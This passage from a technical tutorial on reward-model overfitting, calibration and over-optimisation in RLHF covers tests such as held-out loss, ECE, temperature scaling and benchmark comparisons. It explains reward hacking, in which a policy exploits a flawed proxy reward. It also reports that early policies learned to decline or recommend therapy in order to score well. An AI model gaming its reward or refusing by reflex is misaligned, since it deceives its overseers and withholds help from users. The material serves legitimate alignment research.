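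The KL penalty is a further reason, because it restrains the policy later in training. OpenAI added it to reduce over-optimisation of the reward model, and Meta found that it helped with stability and reduced reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores for answers that people rate poorly. Neither company presents it as a substitute for regularising the reward model, so this reason is an inference. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't correct any errors in the reward model's scores, and best-of-n sampling doesn't use it.

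The effect of data is a stronger argument. Meta's reward models became more accurate with more data and more parameters, and accuracy had not levelled off when the Llama 2 report appeared. In the summarisation project, doubling the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy. At that rate, making up the 2 to 3 points that Verhoeven and colleagues lost through two extra epochs would take two or three doublings of the data. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that stopping in time can improve accuracy as much as collecting several times as much data.

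The choice of data can also fix problems that a general penalty can't. Meta trained its safety reward model mostly on safety comparisons and mixed in 10% helpfulness data. The helpfulness data especially improved accuracy on pairs in which both answers were safe, where the better answer depended on something other than safety. A penalty would have reduced the scores on such pairs without teaching the model which answer was better.

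But these results don't show that a penalty is useless. The Llama 3 team dropped a margin term, which widens the gaps between scores, so that decision is weak evidence about terms that narrow them. More data helps with rare kinds of prompt only if it includes more of them.

Finally, every extra term needs tuning, and trying five strengths of a penalty means training the reward model five times. Lambert writes that many regularisation techniques in RLHF were used in one generation of models and dropped in the next, because researchers often use them to stabilise an experiment that they can later simplify. He also notes that many well-known projects have modified the reward-model loss without agreeing on a best practice.

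The margin fits this pattern, but Lambert's remark about disappearing techniques covers RLHF as a whole, including policy training. A technique can also disappear because a large company has found another solution, such as collecting far more comparisons, so a team with 3,000 comparisons may still need the technique.

### Underfitting as protection for the policy

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar et al., 2023) goes further and argues that a reward model's imperfect fit to its data protects the policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarises this argument as saying that a separately learned reward function is an important source of regularisation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward function, so the policy may end up putting all its probability on a single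 answer.

Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the score gap. Suppose a labeller compares answers A and B once and chooses A. The gap that minimises the pairwise loss is infinite. Δ/β is then infinite too, so the best policy never writes B, however strong the KL penalty is.

Stopping the reward model's training at a gap of 2 avoids this. With β = 0.5, the odds of A over B go up by a factor of e^4, or about 55. With β = 2, the factor is e^1, or about 2.7. The policy can still produce B, and the developer can use β to control how often.

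DPO has no separate model that could stop at a gap of 2. It defines the gap through the policy's own probabilities,

Δ = β · [ log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ],

and puts this gap into the pairwise loss. With a single vote, the loss keeps falling as Δ grows, and Δ can grow without limit only if the probability of the rejected answer goes to zero.

Azar and colleagues proposed an alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the probability that the policy's answer wins a comparison, minus a KL penalty. A probability can't exceed 1, so raising an answer's win rate from 99% to 100% adds only 0.01 to the objective. The same improvement increases the gap between the two answers' Bradley-Terry scores from 4.6 to infinity.

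*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives the resulting loss, which in the notation above is

L = (Δ − 1/2)².

The loss is lowest at a gap of 1/2, even if only one person has judged the pair. With β = 0.1, reaching that gap means multiplying the odds of the preferred answer by e^5, or about 148, and the loss rises again beyond that point. The survey also cites a synthetic experiment by Azar and colleagues on a bandit problem, a simple choice among a few options, in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

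The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that real reward models underfit by a useful amount. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) calls the underfitted reward function crucial to the final policy in RLHF and cites Azar and colleagues for it. However, a bandit problem is much simpler than a language model, and whether a reward model underfits depends on when training stops. A reward model trained for many epochs on data it can rank perfectly has very wide gaps between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, and it loses most of the protection that underfitting gave.

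DPO users can also stop early, but doing so stops the training of the policy itself. With a separate reward model, developers can decide how closely to fit the comparisons independently of how far to move the policy. In both cases, a model stopped early gets some subtle comparisons wrong because it hasn't finished learning.

The argument therefore gives good reason to keep training short, but little reason to leave out a penalty. The policy needs finite gaps, and a well-chosen penalty on the gaps would also keep them finite, regardless of when training stops.

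### How widely developers still use these models

In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry reward model the most common type and says that most preference tuning relies on it, but he gives no figures for how many commercial systems use one. He also describes RLHF as only one part of post-training, the set of methods that turn a pretrained language model into a useful assistant. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. This check isn't learned, so it can't overfit the way a reward model can.

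Many developers now also use a language model as a judge. They give it instructions, a question and two answers, and ask it which answer is better. Lambert attributes the method's popularity to the cost of human preference data, and says many people use these judges instead of reward models to create and work with preference data. On reward model benchmarks, however, the judges tend to do worse than reward models with a scalar head.

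Scores can still grow without bound when a reward model is trained on labels of right and wrong. Outcome reward models, which Lambert calls fairly niche, learn to predict whether a solution will reach the correct answer. Their usual loss is binary cross-entropy, −log σ(s) for a correct solution and −log(1 − σ(s)) for an incorrect one, where s is the model's output. If the model classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its outputs reduces this loss too.

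## How to test a reward model for overfitting and overconfidence

Before training, developers should set aside whole prompts for testing rather than individual comparisons. If labellers ranked nine answers to one prompt, the 36 resulting comparisons share the same nine texts. Splitting the comparisons at random would put those texts in both the training and test sets, and the model would look better than it is. The checks below need three groups of held-out prompts: one to watch during training, one to fit a correction to the scores, and one that stays unused until the end.

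### Held-out loss beside held-out accuracy

The easiest check is to compute the pairwise loss and accuracy on held-out comparisons several times per epoch and plot them together, because either curve alone can mislead. Suppose a model ranks 70 of 100 held-out pairs correctly, each with a score gap of 1, and ranks the other 30 wrongly, each with a gap of −1. Its average loss is 0.61. If more training triples every gap, accuracy is still 70%. The loss on each correct pair falls from 0.31 to 0.05, but the loss on each wrong pair rises from 1.31 to 3.05, so the average rises to 0.95. A model that gives every answer the same score has a lower loss, 0.69.

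| Training loss | Held-out loss | Held-out accuracy | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| falling | falling | rising | the model is still learning |
| falling | rising | level | overconfidence: wrong gaps are growing along with right ones |
| falling | rising | falling | memorisation is damaging the ranking |
| level | level, near the training loss | level | noisy labels, or a model that can't learn more |

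Verhoeven and colleagues saw loss and accuracy get worse together on PRISM, so a developer can't assume that a rising loss comes only from the scale of the rewards.

The running training loss is a poor guide to overfitting during the first epoch, because each pair is new to the model when its loss is computed. Detecting memorisation requires scoring a fixed sample of pairs that the model has already trained on. If accuracy on that sample is far above accuracy on held-out pairs, the model has overfitted.

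Small changes in accuracy may be noise. With 1,000 held-out pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. Two checkpoints tested on the same pairs are easier to tell apart, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If they disagree on 60 pairs and one checkpoint is right on 40 of them, its accuracy is 2 points higher, with a standard error of about 0.8 points on the difference.

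### A reliability table

To measure calibration, one groups held-out pairs by the predicted probability that labellers prefer the higher-scoring answer, then counts how often they did. Here is an invented example with 1,000 pairs:

| Typical gap | Pairs | Predicted agreement | Observed agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 200 | 59.9% | 110 (55.0%) | 4.9 points |
| 1.2 | 300 | 76.9% | 194 (64.7%) | 12.2 points |
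| 2.4 | 300 | 91.7% | 231 (77.0%) | 14.7 points |
| 4.0 | 200 | 98.2% | 176 (88.0%) | 10.2 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the differences, weighted by the number of pairs in each group:

ECE = Σ (pairs in group / all pairs) · |observed − predicted|.

For this table it is 0.2 × 4.9 + 0.3 × 12.2 + 0.3 × 14.7 + 0.2 × 10.2, or about 11.1%. The model is right on 71.1% of pairs, but its average confidence is 82.2%.

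A preference record always lists the preferred answer first, so a table made directly from the records would show a 100% observed rate in every row. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares reward models that also estimate how uncertain each score is, recommends counting every pair in both orders. Looking only at the higher-scoring answer, as the table above does, also avoids this problem. In a plot of observed against predicted probabilities that counts both orders, overconfidence appears as a line flatter than the diagonal and underconfidence as an S-shaped curve.

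Small groups inflate the measured error. If each group has only 20 pairs and the true agreement rate is 75%, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average error of about 8 percentage points, because the observed rate varies by chance. With 200 pairs per group, the error would be about 2.4 points.

A low calibration error also doesn't make a model useful. A model that is right on 71% of pairs and gives all of them the same gap of 0.9 has a calibration error near zero, but it can't tell an easy pair from a hard one. A quick test is to keep only pairs above some gap and see whether accuracy rises. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *WildReward* on a reward model they had trained on users' reactions in real chatbot conversations. Accuracy reached 87% on pairs with a gap above 0.2, which were about half the total. If accuracy doesn't rise with the gap, the gap doesn't show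 how likely the model is to be right, and rescaling won't fix that.

### Temperature scaling

In the invented table every gap is about twice as wide as it should be. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing all gaps by one number, the temperature T, before turning them into probabilities:

P = σ(Δ / T).

The developer picks the T that gives the lowest loss on the second group of held-out prompts. Here T is about 2, and the predictions become 55.0%, 64.6%, 76.9% and 88.1%. The calibration error drops to about 0.1%. The ranking doesn't change, so accuracy stays at 71.1%.

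Fitting a temperature can also help explain a rising loss curve. If a late checkpoint has a higher held-out loss than an early one, the developer can fit a temperature to each and compare the losses again. In the example with 100 pairs, dividing the tripled gaps by 3.5 brings the loss back to 0.61, so only the scale had changed. If the late checkpoint is still worse after rescaling, it has lost information about which answers people prefer.

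A single temperature can't correct a reward model that is overconfident on some pairs and well calibrated on others. Suppose a model assigns a reward gap of 2, which implies 88% confidence, to each of 500 writing pairs and 500 reasoning pairs. Labellers agree with it on 88% of the writing pairs but only 60% of the reasoning pairs, or 74% overall. The fitted temperature is then about 1.9, which lowers every prediction to 74%. The overall calibration error is now zero, but the model is underconfident by 14 points on writing, where it was well calibrated before, and still overconfident by 14 points on reasoning.

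*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same weakness with a weather forecast. A forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain in two kinds of weather looks calibrated if it rains 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other. Making a separate table for each kind of prompt, and for any other division that might matter, such as short and long answers, fixes this. Reward models are likely to need separate tables, given the uneven updates that Xie and colleagues found.

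### Published calibration measurements

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reports that Anthropic's reward models were well calibrated when trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, and slightly underconfident when trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The loss therefore doesn't always produce overconfident models, at least on test data that resemble the training data.

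More recent figures are harder to compare. Peng and colleagues report an ECE of 2.76% for WildReward on the normal level of RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs. Their model doesn't use the pairwise loss. It learns to predict which of four levels a user's reaction falls into, and its scores run from 1 to 4. Since the widest possible gap is 3, the gaps need converting before they can serve as confidence, and the researchers did this with Platt scaling:

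confidence = σ(a · Δ + b).

This is temperature scaling with an added constant b. They fitted a and b on half of the pairs and measured the error on the other half. The 2.76% error therefore shows that WildReward's score gaps can be turned into well-calibrated probabilities on that benchmark with labels from it. It doesn't show that the unscaled scores are calibrated, or that the same a and b would work elsewhere.

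The paper's baseline, ArmoRM, has an error of 8.81%. The paper doesn't state whether ArmoRM's gaps were rescaled the same way, and a mismatch could account for part of the difference in error. ArmoRM also differs from a plain pairwise model because it first learns to rate separate qualities of an answer and then combines the ratings.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports larger differences on RewardBench. Its models give each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. To test calibration, the researchers grouped the ratings into bad, normal and good, and compared the predictions with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. The error was 26.72% for the baseline, 10.62% for the basic ordinal model and 5.18% for a version that also trained on quality labels.

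The results list that baseline only as Qwen-2.5-32B, the general language model from which the ordinal models started. The paper's pairwise reward model, BTRM-32B, isn't part of this comparison, so the baseline's 26.72% calibration error is not evidence about the pairwise loss. The baseline was also much less accurate, at 69.56% against 90.90% for the best ordinal model. For both models, accuracy and calibration error add up to about 96%, as they would if both were about 96% confident on average and the ordinal model was simply right more often. The method may therefore have only improved accuracy, rather than preventing overconfidence as the paper claims.

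WildReward's 2.76% can't be ranked against the ordinal model's 5.18%. The first is for judging which of two answers is better, after rescaling, and the second is for judging the quality of answers in three broad classes on another benchmark.

*RewardUQ* measures calibration on pairs of responses and finds calibration errors below 10% on RewardBench for models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The smaller models put most predictions near 50% but were slightly overconfident when they were certain. However, most of these models were trained with explicit penalties, and the researchers chose their settings partly by requiring a calibration error of at most 5% on validation data. The result is therefore little evidence about reward models trained without penalties or selection for calibration.

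The closest thing to a test of ordinary reward models comes from Thies and colleagues, who took models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, many of them of the Bradley-Terry kind. Each question has four answers, so the researchers turned the four scores into probabilities of being the best with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items:

P(answer i is best) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4)).

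More accurate models were usually better calibrated, but a high leaderboard rank doesn't guarantee good calibration. The link was strongest for safety and for the Focus category, which tests whether a model detects off-topic answers. It was weakest for maths and for instructions with exact constraints. The researchers suggest that a small slip can ruin an answer in these two categories, so confidence tracks correctness less well. Some of the overall link may be arithmetic, because a model that is always very confident has a smaller calibration error if it is right more often.

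None of the 2026 figures shows the calibration error of a plain pairwise model on new human comparisons, so a developer who needs that number has to measure it.

### New prompts, unfamiliar answers and subtle pairs

Held-out pairs from the training source only measure how well the reward model does on similar data, so the next step is to test it on data that differs from that source in one way at a time.

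New prompts from another source test whether the reward model's accuracy depends on familiar topics. Answers from unseen language models test whether it depends on recognising which model wrote each answer. A reward model can do well this way if most training pairs set a strong model against a weak one. A developer can run this test by leaving all of one model's answers out of training and testing on those. A fall in accuracy from 72% to 62% would suggest that the reward model had learned to recognise the models' writing habits instead of quality. Combining old and new prompts with answers from old and new models gives four test sets. The most relevant answers come from the policy that the developer is about to train, because the reward model will have to score them.

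Public benchmarks add comparisons that a developer would find hard to collect. The original RewardBench is now a weak test because some of its material is in training data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports an overall average that excludes it for this reason. In RewardBench 2, the model has to pick the best of four answers, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. If a model ranks the best answer above each of the other three 90% of the time, independently, it picks the best answer only 73% of the time. Scores on the two versions therefore aren't directly comparable, and RewardBench 2's category scores are more informative than its total.

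RM-Bench separates correctness from style. At its easy level, the correct answer also has the more elaborate style. At the normal level both answers have the same style, and at the hard level the wrong answer is the more elaborate one. Peng and colleagues give these accuracies:

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
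| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 94.3% | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 93.9% | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4% | 80.4% | 71.5% | 55.8% |
| WildReward-8B | 86.0% | 83.5% | 78.4% | 69.7% |

The Skywork model ranks second on RewardBench but scores 42.1% on the hard level, where random guessing would score about 50%. This means that style often overrides correctness in its scores. The difference between the easy and hard levels, 46.8 points for Skywork and 13.8 for WildReward-8B, is a rough measure of how much style matters. WildReward's own developers made the comparison, but the other models' drop from easy to hard doesn't depend on how WildReward did.

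### How much labellers disagree

Whether 72% accuracy is good depends on the ceiling set by disagreement between labellers. If labellers agree on 73% of comparisons and all pairs are equally contentious, the ceiling is 84%. If they are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they still agree 73% of the time, but the ceiling falls to 73%. For any other mix of pairs with the same agreement rate, the ceiling lies between 73% and 84%.

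Collecting five votes on each of a few hundred pairs narrows the range and lets a developer compare each prediction with the share of votes. If accuracy is above the ceiling, the most likely explanations are that test data leaked into training or that one consistent source, such as an AI judge, labelled the test data.

The human-preference part of the PPE benchmark may have a low ceiling. All ten reward models that Peng and colleagues tested scored between 59.2% and 64.6% on it, although their RewardBench scores ranged from 83.6% to 95.1%. Such close scores could mean that labellers disagree a lot, or that the models share weaknesses. The ceiling must be at least 68.3%, because *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists a pairwise model from DeepSeek with that score.

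Even a perfectly calibrated reward model can favour the less beneficial answer when people want different things. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer a short answer and 40% strongly prefer a long one. A calibrated model predicts that the short answer wins 60% of the time, so it scores that answer higher, even if the long one would do more good on average. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a general proof of this by Siththaranjan and colleagues. When preferences depend on something the model can't observe, and training pairs are drawn uniformly, the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their average chance of winning, not by their average value to people. Checking the model against preference labels won't reveal this, because the labels record which answer won but not how strongly people preferred it.

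### Overfitting, noisy labels or a learned bias

A reward model can disagree with its test labels because it has overfitted, because the labels are wrong, or because it has learned a bias such as a preference for long answers. To separate these causes, a developer can train two reward models on different halves of the data and compare them on new labelled pairs. Overfitted models often disagree with each other because each has memorised different details. If the two models agree but the label differs, new labellers should judge the pair without seeing the label or the models' choice. The original label was probably wrong if the new labellers side with the models, and the models probably share a bias if they side with the label. The new labellers should also judge some pairs that the models got right, to show how often they reject a correct label.

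Length bias needs a separate test, because labellers often prefer longer answers and a reward model that favours length can therefore score well on a held-out set. The first step is to measure the accuracy of always picking the longer answer. If this rule gets 65% and the reward model gets 74%, the model may have learned less than its accuracy suggests. The next step is to split the pairs by whether labellers preferred the longer or the shorter answer. A model with 90% accuracy on the first group and 45% on the second would also get 74% overall, but it does worse than chance when labellers preferred the shorter answer. The last step is to add a sentence to an answer that repeats what it already says. If the score rises, the model is rewarding length without any gain in content.

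Label errors can also bias a reward model if they all point the same way. Peng and colleagues found that users often reacted badly when a chatbot correctly refused a harmful request, so labels based on those reactions marked good refusals as poor answers. They corrected 572 such labels in a dataset of about 186,000, or 0.3%. Without the correction, their 4-billion-parameter model chose the proper refusal in 28.5% of RM-Bench's normal-level tests, compared with 90.4% with it. Accuracy on chat, maths and code differed by at most one percentage point. On harmless requests, where the helpful answer is the right one, accuracy was higher without the correction, at 97.0% instead of 72.0%. An average over harmful and harmless requests would therefore have hidden most of the drop in refusal accuracy.

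## What it costs when a policy is optimised against the scores

An error in a reward model does harm only if it changes which answers the policy gives. Scores that are all too large by the same factor are fairly harmless. They do not change which answer best-of-n picks, and under a KL penalty they have the same effect as a smaller β, so a developer who knows that all the scores are twice as large as they should be can double β to recover the intended policy. Without a KL penalty, the scale may not matter. Gao and colleagues rescaled their reward models only after the experiments, and argue that this probably did not affect their reinforcement learning because the Adam optimiser adjusts for the size of the loss.

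No choice of β corrects scores that are too high for some answers and right for others.

### A few scores that are far too high

Suppose a policy responds to a prompt with an ordinary answer 80% of the time, a good one 19% of the time and a flawed one 1% of the time. The true rewards of these answers are 0, 1 and −1, so the average is 0.18. The table shows the average true reward after optimisation against each of three reward models. One gives the true rewards as scores, one doubles them, and one scores the ordinary and good answers correctly but gives the flawed answer a 6.

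| Optimisation | Correct scores | All scores doubled | Flawed answer scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.39 | 0.64 | −0.66 |
| KL penalty, β = 4 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Best of 11 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Best of 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.27 |

With β = 1, the single wrong score multiplies the flawed answer's weight by e^(r/β) = e^6, or about 403, raising its share of the policy's answers from 1% to 75%. A larger β limits the damage but also gives up most of the gain. For this reward model, no value of β raises the average true reward above 0.19.

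Best-of-n goes wrong more slowly, because the flawed answer has to be sampled before the reward model can select it. It appears in about 10% of samples of 11 answers and 63% of samples of 100. The true reward therefore rises until n = 11 and then falls. The size of the error makes no difference to best-of-n, so a score of 1.1 for the flawed answer would do as much harm as a score of 6.

A test on held-out comparisons could easily miss this error. If both answers in each pair come from the same policy, the flawed answer appears in only about 2% of pairs, so the error lowers accuracy by at most about 2 points.

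### The founding experiment

Tracking true quality throughout optimisation would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of people. It was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers held back 10% of the pairs and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the rest. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that a gold model is usually much larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture.

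The researchers then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55, so the gold score for a single question doesn't follow a smooth curve.

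Averages over many questions do. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the change in the gold score was close to

R(d) = d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method. Roughly, a measures how fast true quality improves at first, and b how fast the improvement wears off.

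The best place to stop is where the slope of the gain is zero. For best-of-n, this is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the peak is at a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples. The gain falls to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

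The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain, and it can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well. The paper's results do show that over-optimisation can happen without a separate reward model.

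Larger proxies reduced *b*. In reinforcement learning, *a* was nearly the same for proxies of every size, so larger proxies improved the policy about as fast at first but allowed more optimisation before quality fell. More data also raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it was better to begin with, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to get a similar improvement, so a KL limit that works for one method may not work for the other.

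At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same whatever the strength of the KL penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. It did let the policy reach a higher proxy score at that distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. PPO also limits how far the policy moves in each update, so even their runs without a KL penalty were limited to some extent.

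### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they argue, the achievable improvement in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Their derivation treats optimisation as picking the best of many random draws. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, which limits the gain to about √(2 log(2M)) standard deviations. A KL budget of K limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations. The smaller of these two limits applies.

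To test the formula, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy for a single pass on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and measured the peak gold score for best-of-n with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak and a curve in log M explained 99.0%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But the tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise. A similar trend appeared when they sampled the gold model's labels with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of the labels.

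On both curves, the benefits of more data diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but increases √log M by only 40%. The theory also implies that the KL budget should grow with log M, so doubling the number of comparisons adds only 0.69 to it, which for best-of-n means drawing about twice as many answers.

The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts, because each prompt contributed 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, so the improvement may have come as much from new prompts as from additional comparisons.

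In the idealised model, the upper limit holds however one uses the comparisons, so no regularisation of the reward model could exceed it. But the idealised model assumes that each answer's quality is independent of the others', so comparing some answers gives no information about the rest. Real reward models do generalise to answers that no one has compared, and regularisation is meant to improve that generalisation.

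### Two reward models trained on different halves of the data

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a different check, which needs no gold model. Anthropic's researchers split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against one, the "train" model, and used the other, the "test" model, only to score the results. The reward models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

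The train and test reward models' scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the train model gave higher scores than the test model. Larger reward models were more robust. Training the reward models for only one pass over the data, the standard precaution against overfitting, did not prevent this divergence.

The KL penalty did little to constrain the policies. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the KL divergence was usually below 100, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by at most about 0.1 points. A score gap of 0.1 changes a predicted preference from 50% to only 52.5%. The researchers suggest that the penalty may have been unnecessary.

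Disagreement between the two models can come from overfitting or from too little data in each half. It also does not reveal biases that both models share. If both overrate long answers, a policy that writes longer and longer answers will get high scores from both. The researchers call the experiments inconclusive for this reason.

### Repeated rounds of training

Developers can also collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a and b stay the same and the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, the gain increases by b · d · log k. The second round adds 0.69 · b · d, the third 0.41 · b · d and the fourth 0.29 · b · d.

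Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the proxy reward models 70 or 160 million, and the policy 410 million. In each round, the gold model compared new answers for 1,000 instructions.

In the first round, the gold score fell sharply once the KL divergence passed about 200, and became negative. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original fine-tuned model kept positive gold scores even at high KL divergence. The best method trained each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds, then restarted the policy this way. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. This roughly matches the diminishing gains that Gao and colleagues predicted, but their formula assumes that each round continues training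 the previous round's policy.

Continuing from the previous policy was risky. When a policy had exploited one reward model, training on the next often failed to repair the policy, and the average gold score in the third and fourth rounds didn't rise above zero. Starting from a blend of earlier policies worked better, but it couldn't repair the worst runs.

Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds, by averaging either their scores or their weights. With the smaller proxies, neither worked as well as training one model on all the data. Averaging scores came closer with the larger proxies.

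### How much of the damage comes from overfitting

Over-optimisation can result from overfitting, from the policy producing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, from biased labels, or from a mistaken assumption about how preferences work. Experiments with gold models show that it can happen without the last two. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, every label matched the gold score, and the gold model gave each answer a single score. The proxies could get the scale of the scores wrong, because labels without noise don't follow Bradley-Terry probabilities, but the gold score still fell under best-of-n, which uses only the ranking of the answers.

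A test in the same paper bears on memorisation. Training for four epochs instead of one on 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged. Training for one epoch on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. The validation loss was 0.686 after one epoch on the smaller dataset, 0.684 after four epochs on it, and 0.655 after one epoch on the larger dataset.

In that test, the proxies suffered from having too few comparisons rather than from repeated training on them. But a model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of 0.693, so the proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons had learned very little. The labels also contained no mistakes to memorise. Models trained on human labels are more at risk from repetition, as the drop in accuracy after extra epochs on PRISM and COMMUNITY showed.

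Random errors in the scores explain some of the disappointment but not all of it. Suppose a proxy score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions. When selection raises the proxy score by 1, the true reward then rises on average by

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error)).

If the error has a third of the variance of the true reward, the true reward rises by 0.75. Optimisation then improves the answers by less than the scores suggest, but it never makes them worse. The true reward can fall only if some errors are rare and very large, as in the example with three answers, or if errors grow as the policy moves away from the training data. Gao and colleagues think the falls they saw were mainly due to the second kind of error.

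In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted a policy's answers by whether they contained tokens that the reward model's training data didn't support in that context. On pairs whose answers used only supported tokens, the reward model agreed with the gold model 75.9% of the time, about as often as on its ordinary test set. On pairs with unsupported tokens, it agreed only 58.1% of the time. Answers with unsupported tokens became more common as training went on.

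Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference of 17.8 points. The policy has also learned to write the answers from late in training because the proxy overrates them, so one would expect more errors among them even if every token were familiar.

Two other experiments change fewer things at once. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) keeps the original comparisons and labels but gives more weight to comparisons whose answers resemble the current policy's. Retraining the reward model this way every few policy updates gave better results than the baselines on summarisation and chatbot tasks. Since the method collects no new labels, the improvement suggests that a mismatch between the training data and the policy's answers had caused part of the loss in quality.

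The second is a variant tested by Wolf and colleagues, in which each new reward model was trained only on the comparisons from the latest round. It used the same amount of data as the first reward model and the same five epochs, but its comparisons came from a more recent policy. This was enough to prevent the collapse at high KL divergence. Adding the older comparisons improved the results further, so the amount of data mattered as well as its source.

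Biased labels from real people can do similar damage, and simulations can't measure how much. Anthropic's early policies recommended therapy and professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. To collect data on harmlessness, the company had asked workers to choose the more harmful of two answers, so the data contained few examples of a really good response to a difficult request. A policy could get a high score just by declining or recommending professional help. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy can exploit such a preference whether it comes from the labels or from an accidental pattern in the data.

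None of these experiments measures how much of the damage comes from overfitting. In the simulations, having too few comparisons relevant to the policy's current answers seems to matter more than repeated passes over the same data. A more direct test is to change only the reward model's regularisation and measure the gold score, as researchers have done for several of the remedies in later sections.

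In the example with three answers, if a penalty reduced the flawed answer's score from 6 to 1.5 and left the other scores unchanged, the policy's average true reward at β = 1 would rise from −0.66 to 0.35. Correct scores would give 0.39. Best-of-n would not improve, because the flawed answer would still rank first. Correcting the ranking requires giving the reward model evidence that the answer is bad.

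### Restraining the policy instead

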